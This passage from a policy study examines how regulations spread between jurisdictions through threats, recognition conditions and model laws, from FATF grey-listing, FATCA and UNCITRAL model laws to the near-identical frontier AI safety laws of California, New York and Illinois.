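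There is less agreement about whether banks punish listed countries. Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending, but missing data for other variables cut the analysis to 656 quarterly observations. A reanalysis with 2,680 observations found a much smaller effect, which could easily have been due to chance. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $80 billion, that would be $260–520 million a quarter. They partly relied on comparing flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, which helps separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak laws. Only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list.

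A government may respond to the list even if the damage is smaller than it fears, because finance ministries and local bankers act on what they expect foreign banks to do. That would explain why there is strong evidence that listing changes laws but mixed evidence that it affects flows of money. It would also mean that the list might lose influence if governments came to believe that listing did little damage.

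FATF has changed legislation more than it has changed banks' behaviour. Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. The pressure also affects people who have little to do with financial crime. Morse notes that some Caribbean countries are down to one international bank willing to serve local businesses, and that for a while no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. Bank capital rules and low profits also contributed to these withdrawals.

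### Bank capital standards without a blacklist

A financial standard can spread without the threat of a blacklist. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has members from 28 jurisdictions, publishes no list of countries that ignore its standards. The IMF and World Bank assess countries against the committee's separate "core principles" for supervision, but these explicitly do not require governments to adopt the Basel capital rules. Dozens of countries outside the committee have still adopted at least part of those rules.

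Countries outside the Basel Committee have several reasons to adopt its rules. Bank supervisors train together and want the respect of their foreign colleagues. A bank that hopes to open branches abroad may find it easier to get a licence if its home regulator follows Basel. Some countries have a more direct incentive, because EU banks can hold less capital against certain loans to a country whose supervision the European Commission considers equivalent. Serbia, which is not on the committee, has been recognised in this way. So Basel has some recognition conditions, but they are weak compared with the grey list.

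When no one assesses their compliance, governments can adopt just the parts of a standard that suit them. Many poorer countries have adopted Basel's standard formulas for measuring risk but not the provisions that let large banks use their own models, which take much more expertise to supervise. Countries listed by FATF have much less choice because they are given a specific set of reforms.

Since 2012 the committee has also run peer reviews of its own members, in which assessors compare each member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade. Several members, including Switzerland and China, corrected differences during their reviews and received better grades. In 2014 the assessors called the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU nonetheless kept some of the features they had criticised, such as lighter treatment of loans to smaller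 businesses, and suffered no penalty. Peer review seems to get governments to correct differences they don't care much about, but not deliberate ones. The reviews don't cover countries outside the committee, so they can't explain why those countries adopt the Basel rules.

### A tax that led governments to change bank secrecy laws

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) was meant to find Americans who hid money abroad. It requires foreign banks and other financial institutions to report their American customers to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An institution that refuses loses 30% of the interest, dividends and similar income it receives from the United States. A bank with $200 million of such income a year would lose $60 million, far more than most banks could earn by protecting American tax evaders.

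Although this condition formally applied to firms, it worked like one addressed to governments. A foreign bank could avoid the tax by signing an agreement with the IRS, but in many countries bank secrecy or data protection law prohibited banks from sending customers' details to a foreign tax authority. A bank there had to pay the American tax, break its own country's law or give up American investments, and only its government could remove the conflict.

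The US Treasury offered governments two model agreements. Under Model 1, a government requires its banks to report American customers to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, which Switzerland and Japan chose, banks report directly to the IRS and the government removes the legal obstacles. Banks that follow either model escape the 30% tax. More than a hundred governments signed agreements or reached them in substance, most of them on Model 1. Under some versions of Model 1, the United States also agrees to send the foreign government information about its residents' American accounts, though less than it receives.

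In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the Common Reporting Standard at the request of the G20. The standard drew heavily on Model 1, but it covers the tax residents of all participating countries, whereas FATCA covers only Americans. Governments began exchanging information under it in 2017, and more than a hundred now take part, though the United States does not.

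The Common Reporting Standard has no withholding tax, but governments still faced pressure to adopt it. An OECD-backed forum reviews whether they apply it, and the EU considers the exchange of account information when it lists uncooperative tax havens. Cost probably mattered too, because by 2014 many banks had already built systems to identify foreign customers for FATCA, and governments had amended their secrecy laws. Extending the system to other countries' taxpayers was cheaper than starting from nothing. Unlike FATCA, the standard also gave each government information it could use to collect its own taxes.

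### Chips and databases

Other countries quickly met the reciprocity condition in the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Japan passed a chip law in 1985, and the European Community required its members to protect chip designs in a directive of December 1986. The EU's Database Directive of 1996 had a similar condition, but the United States never adopted equivalent protection.

Firms had different ways around the two conditions. A foreign chip maker could also get American protection by selling a design in the United States before selling it anywhere else, but this was of little use to a Japanese company whose first customers were usually Japanese electronics firms. An American database company could qualify for the European right through a subsidiary with a genuine business in the EU. Large publishers, which had the most to gain from an American database law, already had such subsidiaries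 and so had less need of the law than other companies.

Domestic opposition also differed. Few organised groups wanted to copy chip designs, whereas American scientists, libraries and internet companies wanted to reuse data and fought the database bills. The bills also raised constitutional doubts, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that copyright does not protect facts. The United States already had a thriving database industry without the right. In 2005 the European Commission's own evaluation found no proof that the right had increased database production in Europe, so a government that looked at the results would have had little reason to copy it.

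Bargaining power may explain some of the contrast, since the United States made the demand over chips but was the target of the one over databases. American influence also helped make chip protection a general obligation. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect chip designs, so countries that joined later had to legislate even if they had no chip industry.

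### Trade agreements and drug test data

Before selling a new medicine, a drug company has to give regulators the results of clinical trials. Makers of generic copies would like to rely on those results instead of repeating the trials. Data exclusivity prevents this, which delays competition even when no patent applies (Palmedo 2021). Countries without a drug industry seem to have little reason to adopt it, because they face higher prices and have no local companies to benefit.

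Michael (2016), in *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection*, counted fourteen countries that protected drug test data before 1990, all highly developed, and sixty more that had done so since. Michael used event history analysis to test whether a country became more likely to adopt such protection when it signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU. Both correlated strongly with adoption, even with controls for several political and economic variables. The analysis did not support explanations based on learning, mimicry or the influence of international organisations.

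The correlation with trade agreements is not surprising, since the United States often made data protection a condition of signing one. But the correlation alone cannot show whether a government gave in to pressure or would have adopted the rule anyway, so Michael also read leaked US diplomatic cables and public documents from EU accession talks. The cables showed that governments opposed data protection during trade negotiations and then accepted it. Countries joining the EU tried to delay it as long as possible, and adopted it on average four years before they became members. These documents are much better evidence of coercion than the timing alone, because they show what governments wanted before they agreed.

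The finding on learning and mimicry should be treated with more caution, because researchers have no good measure of either and a statistical test can easily miss them. Morin and Gold (2014) studied more broadly how countries adopt foreign intellectual property rules and found a larger role for other mechanisms. They argue that coercion tends to start the process and then fades, and that contracts between countries, socialisation and regulatory competition largely replace it. Both accounts could be right if a government first adopts a rule under pressure and its officials and courts later come to see it as normal.

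In these negotiations, the United States or the EU set the terms, and the other government had to legislate to get what it wanted. A government could accept higher drug prices in return for a benefit unrelated to medicines, such as better market access for its farmers or clothing manufacturers, who would lobby for the whole agreement. This helps explain how a rule with few local supporters can spread widely. But as Palmedo points out, the terms of a trade agreement generally take effect only when the country puts them into its own law, so a count of signed agreements would overstate copying.

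### When threats lead governments to copy

Comparing the cases suggests that threats work best when firms have no other way to avoid the loss.

| Threat | Could firms avoid the loss without a new law at home? | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| EU equivalence for rating agencies | Yes, through endorsement | Canada drafted matching rules, then shelved them |
| EU equivalence for clearing houses | Yes, by changing their own rules once the EU accepted this | The United States kept its margin policy |
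| FATF grey list | Mostly not | Almost all listed countries passed strong laws |
| FATCA | Not where secrecy law prohibited reporting | More than a hundred made agreements |
| US chip act | Only by selling first in the United States | Japan and the European Community soon legislated |
| EU Database Directive | Yes, through an EU subsidiary | The United States passed no law |
| US trade deals and EU accession | No | Many adopted data protection they had opposed |

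The Canadian case is the most convincing, because the regulators gave the alternative route as their reason for postponing the amendments. In the other cases, the size of the threat and the power of the country making it also varied. An alternative route could also weaken the grey list. Morse describes companies that sell banks risk profiles of individual foreign banks. If lenders came to trust these profiles more than a country's listing, a careful bank in a listed country could keep its foreign business without any change in the law, and would have less reason to lobby for one.

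A threat also needs to hurt people who can influence the government. Banks are few, well organised and close to finance ministries, so they can get laws passed when they stand to lose foreign business. The people a new law would hurt may be much less organised, such as patients who will face higher drug prices some years later. The American database bills failed partly because the groups they would have hurt were better organised than those facing the foreign threat.

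Clear criteria help because a government will make a painful change more readily if it knows that the change will end the penalty. FATF tells each listed country what to do, while the Commission's decisions on whom to recognise can also depend on trade and politics. But precise criteria also encourage governments to comply only on paper. FATF's effectiveness ratings discourage this, but they depend more on the assessors' judgement.

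Finally, other jurisdictions have to trust the body that makes the list. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, attributes much of FATF's authority to its technical expertise and access to information. Zerden also cites Morse's finding that at least eighteen official US allies have been on the grey list, which makes it harder to dismiss the list as a tool of American foreign policy. In February 2019, the European Commission tried to publish its own money-laundering list of 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The US and Saudi governments objected, and the EU's member states unanimously rejected the list within a month.

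## Model laws and texts that are easy to copy

No government rewarded American states for copying the Washington Privacy Act or threatened those that refused, so the bill must have spread because of its text, the lobbyists behind it, or both. Some international bodies write laws purely so that legislatures can enact them. Both kinds of text are the best cases for studying how a law's wording affects copying, because adopters face little or no pressure.

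### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people take up an innovation more readily if it has certain attributes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Questions addressed by evidence (Rogers)* (1998) phrases them as questions about a new technology. Applied to a regulation, they are:

- Relative advantage: how much better is the rule than what the government already has?
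- Compatibility: does it fit the country's existing law, values and needs?
- Complexity: how hard is it to understand and use?
- Trialability: can the government try it on a limited scale, for example in one industry or with an expiry date?
- Observability: can other governments see the results?

Complexity should slow adoption, and the other four should speed it up. Most of the attributes depend on the adopter as well as the rule. For example, a law that gives new powers to a data protection authority is compatible with the institutions of a country that already has one, but a country without one would have to create the authority first.

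Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied Rogers's list to 27 criminal justice policies that spread among American states between 1973 and 2002. They used a survey to rate the policies on each attribute, then tested whether the ratings helped predict which states adopted which policies. Relative advantage, compatibility and complexity all affected the likelihood of adoption. The attributes also affected how much a state's choice depended on its neighbours and on learning from earlier adopters. So a rule's design may influence how it spreads as well as how far. For example, legislators can hardly learn from another state's policy if nobody can see its effects there.

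Keeping to one field made the policies easier to compare, since much the same committees and officials would have dealt with all of them. But with only 27 policies, it is hard to separate the effects of five attributes that tend to occur together. Ratings made after the laws have spread may also be biased, because someone who knows that forty states passed a law may judge it more advantageous and more compatible for that reason.

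### Do simple rules spread faster?

Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared the speed at which 81 policies spread among the states. He used the Bass model, which marketing researchers developed to forecast sales of new products. If F is the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted, the model can be written as

rate of new adoption = (a + b × F) × (1 − F)

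The constant a measures outside influences that reach every state at once, such as a federal mandate. The constant b measures the strength of imitation, which has a larger effect as more states adopt. When a is close to zero, the share of states that have adopted takes about 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Type of policy | Number of policies | Average b | Years from 10% to 90%, if a is zero |
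|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 8 | 1.28 | 3.4 |
| Smoking regulation | 3 | 0.35 | 13 |
| Professional licensing | 5 | 0.27 | 16 |
| All policies | 81 | 1.03 | 4.3 |

Boushey argues that child welfare policies spread quickly because they are simple and popular. The Amber Alert, a system for publicising child abductions, had a diffusion rate (b) of 3.01, which implies that adoption rose from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. Licensing rules, by contrast, interest few voters, and the professions they cover often resist them.

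Statistical tests gave only weak support to the difference between the groups. Child welfare policies also varied a great deal, and the slowest of them had the same b as the average licensing rule. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of popularity. Boushey included only policies that at least ten states had adopted, so his results concern how fast successful policies spread and don't explain why others failed.

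Mallinson's *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) measured how quickly 172 policies spread and treated complexity and public attention separately. Federal financial incentives cut the time to adoption by about 39%. Complex policies took about 30% longer when the public was not worried about the subject, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Unexpectedly, simple policies spread more slowly when more people named their subject as the country's most important problem, although newspaper coverage was associated with faster adoption. A later replication, Menon and Mallinson's *Policy Diffusion Speed*, confirmed that complexity changes the effect of public attention, but the results varied substantially between sets of policies.

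Mallinson's measure of complexity is also too crude to support many conclusions about design. It counts a policy as complex if it falls in a field such as energy, pollution, health care or tax. REACH and RoHS would probably both count as complex because both deal with pollution, even though RoHS is much simpler. Simpler rules probably spread faster, and the history of RoHS supports this, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much faster.

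Mallinson found that four health insurance rules, including limits on excluding people with existing illnesses, began to spread in 1990 and did so in about a quarter of the time that otherwise similar policies took. Of the 47 states that adopted at least one, 19 adopted all four in the same year. Perhaps legislators find it easier to pass related rules together. But this was the only such cluster in the data, and in 1996 Congress imposed similar requirements on insurers nationwide, which gave states another reason to act.

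### One general statute or many narrow ones

Schwartz makes a similar argument about data protection. The EU has relied on an omnibus law, a single statute that covers both companies and public bodies. The United States has separate federal laws for credit reporting, video rentals, financial institutions and so on. A foreign drafter who liked the American approach would have to find and adapt many statutes, and the result would still leave gaps. Schwartz draws on the legal historian Alan Watson, who thought accessibility was one of the main things that determined whether other countries would borrow a law.

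The EU chose this form to bring its members' laws into line, not to influence other countries. Several European states had passed their own general data protection laws in the 1970s, so the 1995 directive set out common principles for national parliaments to write into their statutes. It was rather like a model law, except that all members, including countries that joined later, had to adopt it. GDPR applies directly but leaves some decisions to member states. For instance, it sets the age at which children can consent to the use of their data at sixteen, but lets members lower it to thirteen.

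Schwartz's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it rests on a comparison of two systems, and the EU could also offer adequacy decisions while the United States had no equivalent. The Washington framework, which most of the American states copied, is also a single general statute, but it covers businesses and not government agencies. So a single self-contained text may matter more than covering both the public and private sectors.

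A general law is also harder to enforce than to copy. Natarajan, Rinke and Weise (2021), in *Dawn of a new era of global data protection?*, argue that other countries can't transfer GDPR's standards one for one. They write that passing a law is fairly achievable, but governments with little money or administrative capacity may be unable to enforce it. They add that a law based on consent depends on people understanding what they are agreeing to, which is a poor assumption where many have little experience of digital services.

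This objection applies especially to omnibus laws. A government that passes a privacy rule for banks can ask its bank supervisor to enforce it. A law that covers hospitals, shops, schools and the police needs a regulator that understands all of them and can stand up to other parts of the government. The omnibus form, which Schwartz credits with spreading data protection, may therefore also encourage paper compliance. The Washington framework avoids this problem by giving enforcement to state attorneys general, who already enforce consumer law.

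### How UNCITRAL writes laws for other people to enact

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws on commercial subjects. According to its leaflet about its work, a convention binds the states that join it, while a model law is a text that legislatures enact as part of their own law. UNCITRAL also writes legislative guides, which discuss policy choices and recommend solutions.

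The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a model arbitration law in 1985 and amended it in 2006. Arbitration lets companies take a dispute to private judges of their choosing. The model law sets out when courts must leave a dispute to arbitrators and the limited grounds on which they may overturn the result. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce gives electronic messages the same legal standing as paper. For example, an electronic message satisfies a statute that requires a written document if people can retrieve and use the message later. Ordinary courts can apply both model laws, so a country doesn't need a new agency.

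UNCITRAL leaves some choices open in its model laws so that countries can fit the laws into their own legal systems. The arbitration model has a blank where each country names the court that supervises arbitrators. It also offers two versions of the article defining an arbitration agreement, one that requires a written record and one that doesn't. The electronic commerce model includes suggested wording for countries that want a narrower law, such as one limited to international messages.

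Too many changes to a model law would defeat its purpose, since a foreign company wants to find the law it already knows. In its commentary on the arbitration model, UNCITRAL therefore encourages states to "make as few changes as possible". The electronic commerce model comes with a guide that explains its provisions to legislators. UNCITRAL also keeps a database of court decisions that apply its texts, so judges in a country that has just adopted one can see how foreign courts have interpreted it. A legislature that copies an ordinary foreign statute rarely gets such help.

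One of UNCITRAL's priorities is helping governments draft commercial law. According to its *Technical Assistance and Coordination*, the World Bank and other development agencies use UNCITRAL texts as a benchmark in their law reform work. This may put some pressure on countries that depend on development finance, though far less than FATF's grey list does.

UNCITRAL counts 93 states with arbitration laws based on or influenced by its model law. Including provinces, territories and American states brings the total to 127 jurisdictions. For its model law on electronic commerce, the figures are 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. These totals include laws that differ a good deal from the models, and UNCITRAL warns that its lists are only indicative.

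The lists are most informative when read side by side, because the same body wrote both models:

| | Arbitration | Electronic commerce |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states, out of 27 | 17 | 4 |
| US states, out of 50 | 8 | 49 |

A model law seems to do best where no other text already covers its subject. The EU had its own directives on electronic signatures and electronic commerce by 2000, so its members had little use for a UN text. The EU had no general arbitration law, and most members turned to UNCITRAL's model. In the United States, a federal statute of 1925 already governed most commercial arbitration, but contract law, which electronic commerce affects, belongs largely to the states.

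A jurisdiction's reputation also affects whether it adopts a model law. England, France, Switzerland, Sweden and New York, which have long-established arbitration centres, are missing from the arbitration list, while Singapore and Hong Kong are on it. Companies were already willing to arbitrate in London under English law, but a newer centre can reassure foreign lawyers by adopting a text they recognise, so this is also a case of competition between governments.

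### Treaties, regional models and chemical labels

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection convention, takes a stricter approach. It is the only binding international treaty on the subject, and countries outside Europe may join if the Council invites them. Natarajan and colleagues counted 55 parties in March 2021, nine of them outside the Council: Argentina, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia and Uruguay.

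The Council of Europe opened Convention 108+, an updated version of its data protection treaty, for signature in October 2018. It was to take effect once all existing parties had ratified it, or in October 2023 if 38 had done so by then. By March 2021, 43 countries had signed but only ten had ratified, and the treaty did not take effect in October 2023. Joining requires a country to comply with most of what GDPR requires, according to Natarajan and colleagues. A government that wants only some of those rules can enact them without joining and remain free to change them later. So the treaty probably does more to hold committed countries to a standard than to attract new ones.

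More than thirty of the states on UNCITRAL's electronic commerce list have also put provisions from a 2005 UN convention into their domestic law, in effect using the treaty as a second model law. A country can do this without becoming a party to the convention.

Regional models are easier to adapt. In the early 2010s the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, worked with regional organisations to produce model data protection laws for the Caribbean and southern Africa, with EU funding. A country that uses one of these models may therefore be copying European law indirectly. This could help explain why McNicholas and Crum found regional families of data protection laws more often than direct copies of GDPR. But a shared model doesn't guarantee uniform laws. Zambia and Zimbabwe both belong to the southern African organisation that adopted the model, but their laws differ.

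The United Nations published the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2003. It sets criteria for classifying chemicals by hazards, such as how poisonous or flammable they are, and gives each category a standard symbol, warning word and hazard statement. Countries can adopt it in "building blocks". A government may leave out some types of hazard, but it is supposed to use the common criteria for those it covers. Governments can therefore adopt only part of the system without their labels contradicting each other, which was a problem with the Asian versions of RoHS.

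The EU wrote GHS into law in 2008, and the US workplace safety regulator did so in 2012. But when Congress reformed chemicals law in 2016, it declined to adopt a general registration duty like REACH's. The two US decisions came from different parts of the government but concerned the same industry and many of the same exporters. American employers already had to label hazardous chemicals, so GHS changed the content of an existing duty, while registration would have been a new and much more expensive one. In Rogers's terms, GHS was more compatible and less complex. American officials had also helped write GHS, which gave it a political advantage over REACH, a European law.

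### Model bills in the American states

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission produced the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which draws on UNCITRAL's model law on electronic commerce. Every American state except New York has enacted it. A Canadian counterpart finished its own version the same year, and all thirteen provinces and territories have laws based on it. Together, the two uniform acts account for 66 of the 171 jurisdictions on UNCITRAL's list. The American commission has an advantage over a UN body such as UNCITRAL because its members are state-appointed lawyers who are expected to promote the finished acts in their home legislatures.

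Professional and advocacy groups can also spread model laws. In the 1960s the states passed laws requiring doctors and others to report suspected child abuse. Boushey, following earlier research, attributes their rapid spread to a model state law that circulated through a professional network, without any order from the federal government. The American Legislative Exchange Council's network is different because its members include state legislators, who can introduce its model bills in their own states.

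But a well-drafted model from a respected body may not be copied at all. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission approved a Uniform Personal Data Protection Act, which gave companies more freedom than the Washington bill to use data in ways that people would expect. No state has enacted it. By then Virginia and Colorado had already passed laws based on the Washington bill, even though that bill had no official status as a model and had failed in its own legislature. Companies had begun preparing to comply with those laws, and a state that chose the commission's text would have given them a different set of rules to follow.

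### Does a model cause adoption?

A model law can lead a government to legislate, or it can supply the wording for a law the government would have passed anyway. The number of adoptions doesn't show which of these happened.

Few laws have spread as quickly as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The model text probably explains why the states' laws are similar, but only part of why they passed so quickly. By UNCITRAL's dates, the first two states enacted it in 1999, followed by 22 of the remaining 48 (46%) in 2000 and 14 of the remaining 26 (54%) in 2001. But online commerce was growing fast in every state, and Utah had passed a law on digital signatures as early as 1995. Congress also made electronic signatures valid nationwide in June 2000. It allowed a state to replace most of the federal rules with its own if the state enacted the uniform act as the commission had approved it. This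 recognition condition rewarded exact copying.

Almost all EU members passed laws on electronic commerce without using UNCITRAL's model, which suggests that such laws would have appeared without UNCITRAL. Elsewhere, the model may have mattered mainly because it was the most convenient text available. FATCA's model agreements were also convenient, since they saved governments from negotiating from scratch, but their reason to sign was the 30% tax.

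A model law is most likely to cause adoption where a government wants to legislate but lacks the staff to draft the law. Many of the countries on the electronic commerce list are small, and Kiribati (2021), Timor-Leste (2024) and the Marshall Islands (2025) joined it nearly thirty years after UNCITRAL finished the text. A country with a handful of government lawyers might have waited even longer if it had to draft the law itself. This is an inference from who adopted and when, and drafting histories could test it. If officials in these countries began work only after UNCITRAL or a development agency offered help, the model and that help probably caused the law.

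A model law saves a government drafting work, but drafting is only a small part of the work of adopting a regulation that requires a new agency or angers an industry. UNCITRAL's model laws on arbitration and electronic commerce may have been adopted so widely because they mostly give businesses options they want and existing courts can apply them.

### What adopters keep and what they change

Governments that copy data protection law tend to keep the definitions and the list of individual rights. Schwartz quotes Greenleaf's 2018 remark that other jurisdictions had already enacted a "surprisingly high amount" of two new European ideas, the right to have one's data erased and the right to move it to another company. Brazil's 2018 law is modelled on the GDPR and has the same name in Portuguese.

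Jurisdictions that copy a law often lower its penalties. GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. Brazil's limit is 2% of revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue, €200 million of it from Brazil, the maximum fine under GDPR is €400 million, while 2% of its Brazilian revenue is €4 million. Kenya's law, also close to GDPR in structure, sets the maximum at 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is *lower*.

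Countries also change the regulator when they copy a law. Brazil's president vetoed the articles that would have created a data protection authority, arguing that Congress had no power to set one up. The government then placed the authority inside the presidency and gave it formal independence only in 2022. Colombia and Singapore also kept their regulators inside government.

Virginia's privacy law borrows selectively from European law. It uses the European terms "controller" for an organisation that decides how to use personal data and "processor" for one that handles data on its behalf. It also gives people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. But it has no dedicated regulator, and the maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation.

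Governments copy definitions and lists of rights more readily than fines and independent regulators. Matching definitions help companies that work in several countries, and a list of rights costs the government little to enact. Fines have to fit with the country's other penalties, and an independent regulator needs a budget and takes power away from ministers. Similarity scores may overstate how much a government has copied, because they detect definitions and rights most easily.

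Some countries add institutions when they adopt a model law, rather than remove them. In 22 of the 88 states on UNCITRAL's electronic commerce list, the provisions on electronic signatures and certification don't follow the model. Some of these countries wanted more supervision than UNCITRAL had proposed. India's 2000 law, for example, created an official to license the companies that vouch for digital signatures.

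Governments may be more likely to keep the expensive parts of a law they copy if someone will check. UNCITRAL lists an enactment even if the law departs from the model, and no country loses market access for departing from it. By contrast, a government seeking an adequacy decision has to show the European Commission that it has an independent regulator. Brazil's authority was independent by the time the Commission approved the country in January 2026.

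## How frontier AI rules spread from California to New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois enacted nearly the same law on frontier AI in a little over nine months. No outside body had drafted a model law for them, and copying did not bring a state market access or official recognition. The federal government was also trying to discourage state AI laws. The text must have spread because legislators, governors and companies found it acceptable, much as the Washington Privacy Act did.

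### From a vetoed bill to a shared text

California's first attempt failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

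After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report emphasised transparency, and Wiener rewrote an existing bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations.

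New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a month before Wiener's rewrite, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) noted that SB 53 mirrored the New York bill, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. The two bills may therefore have influenced each other, although both could also draw on SB 1047.

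California legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. A summer draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained that the 2030 date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. A later California Legislature analysis lists other cuts, including lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

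The original RAISE Act was stricter. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly independent audit, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing to replace the entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Legislators refused at first, then won some changes.

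Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature had decided to regulate before California's law existed, so it borrowed mainly the wording from California.

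Illinois took up the subject later, when both texts were available. One bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, followed California so closely that it proposed a public computing project called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, into law on 6 July 2026. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the laws of California and New York.

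### What the states copied and what they changed

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework". California defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and New York and Illinois use the same words. Other definitions differ only in grammar. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", while Illinois uses "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model".

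The table compares the main clauses. The Illinois column follows the engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed.

| Clause | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
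| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
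| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
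| Registration and fee for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |

All three laws also limit "catastrophic risk" to incidents involving a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Each of the three laws requires every frontier developer to report safety incidents but penalizes only those with more than $500 million in revenue for failing to report. Three legislatures are unlikely to have produced this odd gap independently. New York also copied California's stated reasons for acting, including a sentence about developers who already publish frameworks voluntarily, and changed little more than the word "reporting" to "information".

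Illinois combined the two earlier laws. Its whistleblower protections follow California's, while the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the registration scheme follow New York's. The audit requirement appears in neither law, but the original RAISE Act and the draft of SB 53 both included it before it was dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it among the Illinois law's most distinctive features.

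New York's legislators won smaller changes to the framework. Under their law, developers must describe how they "handle" each risk, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, thinks this may make no practical difference. The reporting deadline matters more, because it is shorter and starts as soon as a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

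There is a plausible reason why the states copied the publishing duties but changed the reporting and enforcement. Anyone in New York can already read a framework that a developer posts online to comply with California law, so New York gains little by writing its own version of that duty. But developers send incident reports to a state agency, which may keep them confidential, so a state needs its own law if it wants its officials to receive them promptly. It also needs its own law to bring its own enforcement cases.

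### Why the text spread

Bills that have not passed help in judging the possible explanations. CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, discusses two that were still pending. Massachusetts S. 2630 is close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and 15-day deadline, and no compulsory audit. Michigan H.B. 4668, which resembles the original RAISE Act, identifies large developers by what they spend on computing, requires outside audits and places duties on the auditors.

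**Bargaining by the governor** explains well why New York chose the text it did. Governor Hochul could have vetoed the RAISE Act, so its sponsors had to accept a weaker law or risk getting none. Bargaining explains Illinois less well, because legislators there had put the shared text into their bill before it reached the governor. It also can't explain the delay in Michigan and Massachusetts, where neither bill had reached the governor.

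Hochul's power also does not explain why she chose California's text over another weaker one. Her stated reason, quoted by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), was to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

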